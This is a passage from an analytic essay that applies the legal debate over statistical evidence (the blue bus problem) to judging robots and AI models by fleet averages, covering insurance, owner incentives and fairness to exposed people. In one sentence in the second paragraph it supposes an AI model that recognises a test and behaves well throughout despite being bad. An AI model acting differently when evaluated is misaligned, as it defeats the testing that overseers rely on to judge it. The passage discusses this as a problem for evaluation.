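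Enoch and colleagues themselves don't think courts should care about knowledge for its own sake, an attitude that their later paper *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* calls "knowledge-fetishism". They defend the law's suspicion of statistics mainly by its effect on incentives. If a court decides by market share, the Blue Bus Company pays for every accident in which nobody identified the bus, including the 30% that its rivals caused. Its rivals pay for none of them, even when their drivers are careless. The company's drivers can't change the verdict by driving carefully, because it depends on how many buses the company owns. This argument is stronger than the appeal to knowledge, because it gives a practical reason to prefer a witness to statistics even when the two are equally accurate. But it doesn't justify a complete ban on statistics, because a court could make each company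 pay its market share of the damages, which would at least spread the costs over all the companies that might be responsible.

The argument about knowledge applies to machines as well as to people. If the firm believes that a robot is good only because 90% of the fleet is, its belief is not sensitive, because it would believe the same about a bad robot. After 100 clean jobs the belief is sensitive, because a bad robot would almost certainly have failed by then. If an AI model can recognise a test, even a very long test may never produce a sensitive belief, because a bad model could behave well throughout. But the firm doesn't need to know that a robot is good before sending it out. It needs the probability that the robot is good and the consequences of being right or wrong. Enoch and colleagues agree that statistics can make an action reasonable without giving knowledge, as when someone avoids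 the sandwiches from a deli with a bad record.

Scrapping a robot for the faults of its fleet is not unfair to the robot, but judging robots by their class average can be unfair to the people behind them. If customers and regulators judge every robot by the average for its type, a manufacturer that spends more on reliability gets no reward for it, much as a careful bus company gets none for its driving if it is judged by the average for all bus companies. Fairness also matters when a robot injures someone and a court has to decide whether its owner was negligent, because the court is then judging a person.

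### Who bears the loss

An insurer is best placed to use the average. If it covers all 10,000 robots in the mixed fleet, it can charge $590 each plus expenses without knowing which ones are bad. Competition may still force it to collect data, because a rival that can identify the good robots could insure them for little more than $100 each and leave the first insurer with bad ones that cost it $5,000 each. The average is also an unsafe basis for premiums if the robots share one design, since they would then be all good or all bad. The insurer would collect $5.9 million in premiums and face claims of either about $1 million or about $50 million.

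Someone who owns a single robot can't spread her risk in this way. At $800 she expects to gain $210, but she has a 10% chance of losing about $4,200. If failures cost little, she can use the robot's first jobs as a test, since a bad robot has a 96% chance of failing at least twice in its first hundred jobs. She needs the data before she starts if a single failure could ruin her or kill somebody.

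The owner may also have too little reason to get the data. Suppose she pays only $10 of the $100 that each failure costs, and other people bear the rest. A bad robot then costs her $500 in failures but still earns her $300 net, so she would use it even if she knew it was bad. A perfect test is therefore worth nothing to her, although it would save $420 per robot when everyone's losses are counted. A regulator can correct this by making her pay the full cost or by requiring the test. Requiring the test makes sense only if it costs less than the harm it prevents. This is much easier to justify for a shared design, where one set of trials covers every copy, than for thousands of robots that each need their own.

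The people exposed to the robots may get none of the $800. A pedestrian who meets a different robot every day faces roughly the fleet's average risk, while someone whose street is always served by the same robot faces that robot's own rate. Thoma points out that maximising expected utility takes no account of how a risk is shared out, so harming a particular one of two people counts the same as tossing a coin to decide which of them is harmed. The average may therefore justify using the whole fleet without justifying the risk to someone who lives beside a bad robot. That person has a stronger reason than the owner to want a test or a cautious limit, but usually has no right to inspect the robot or see its records.
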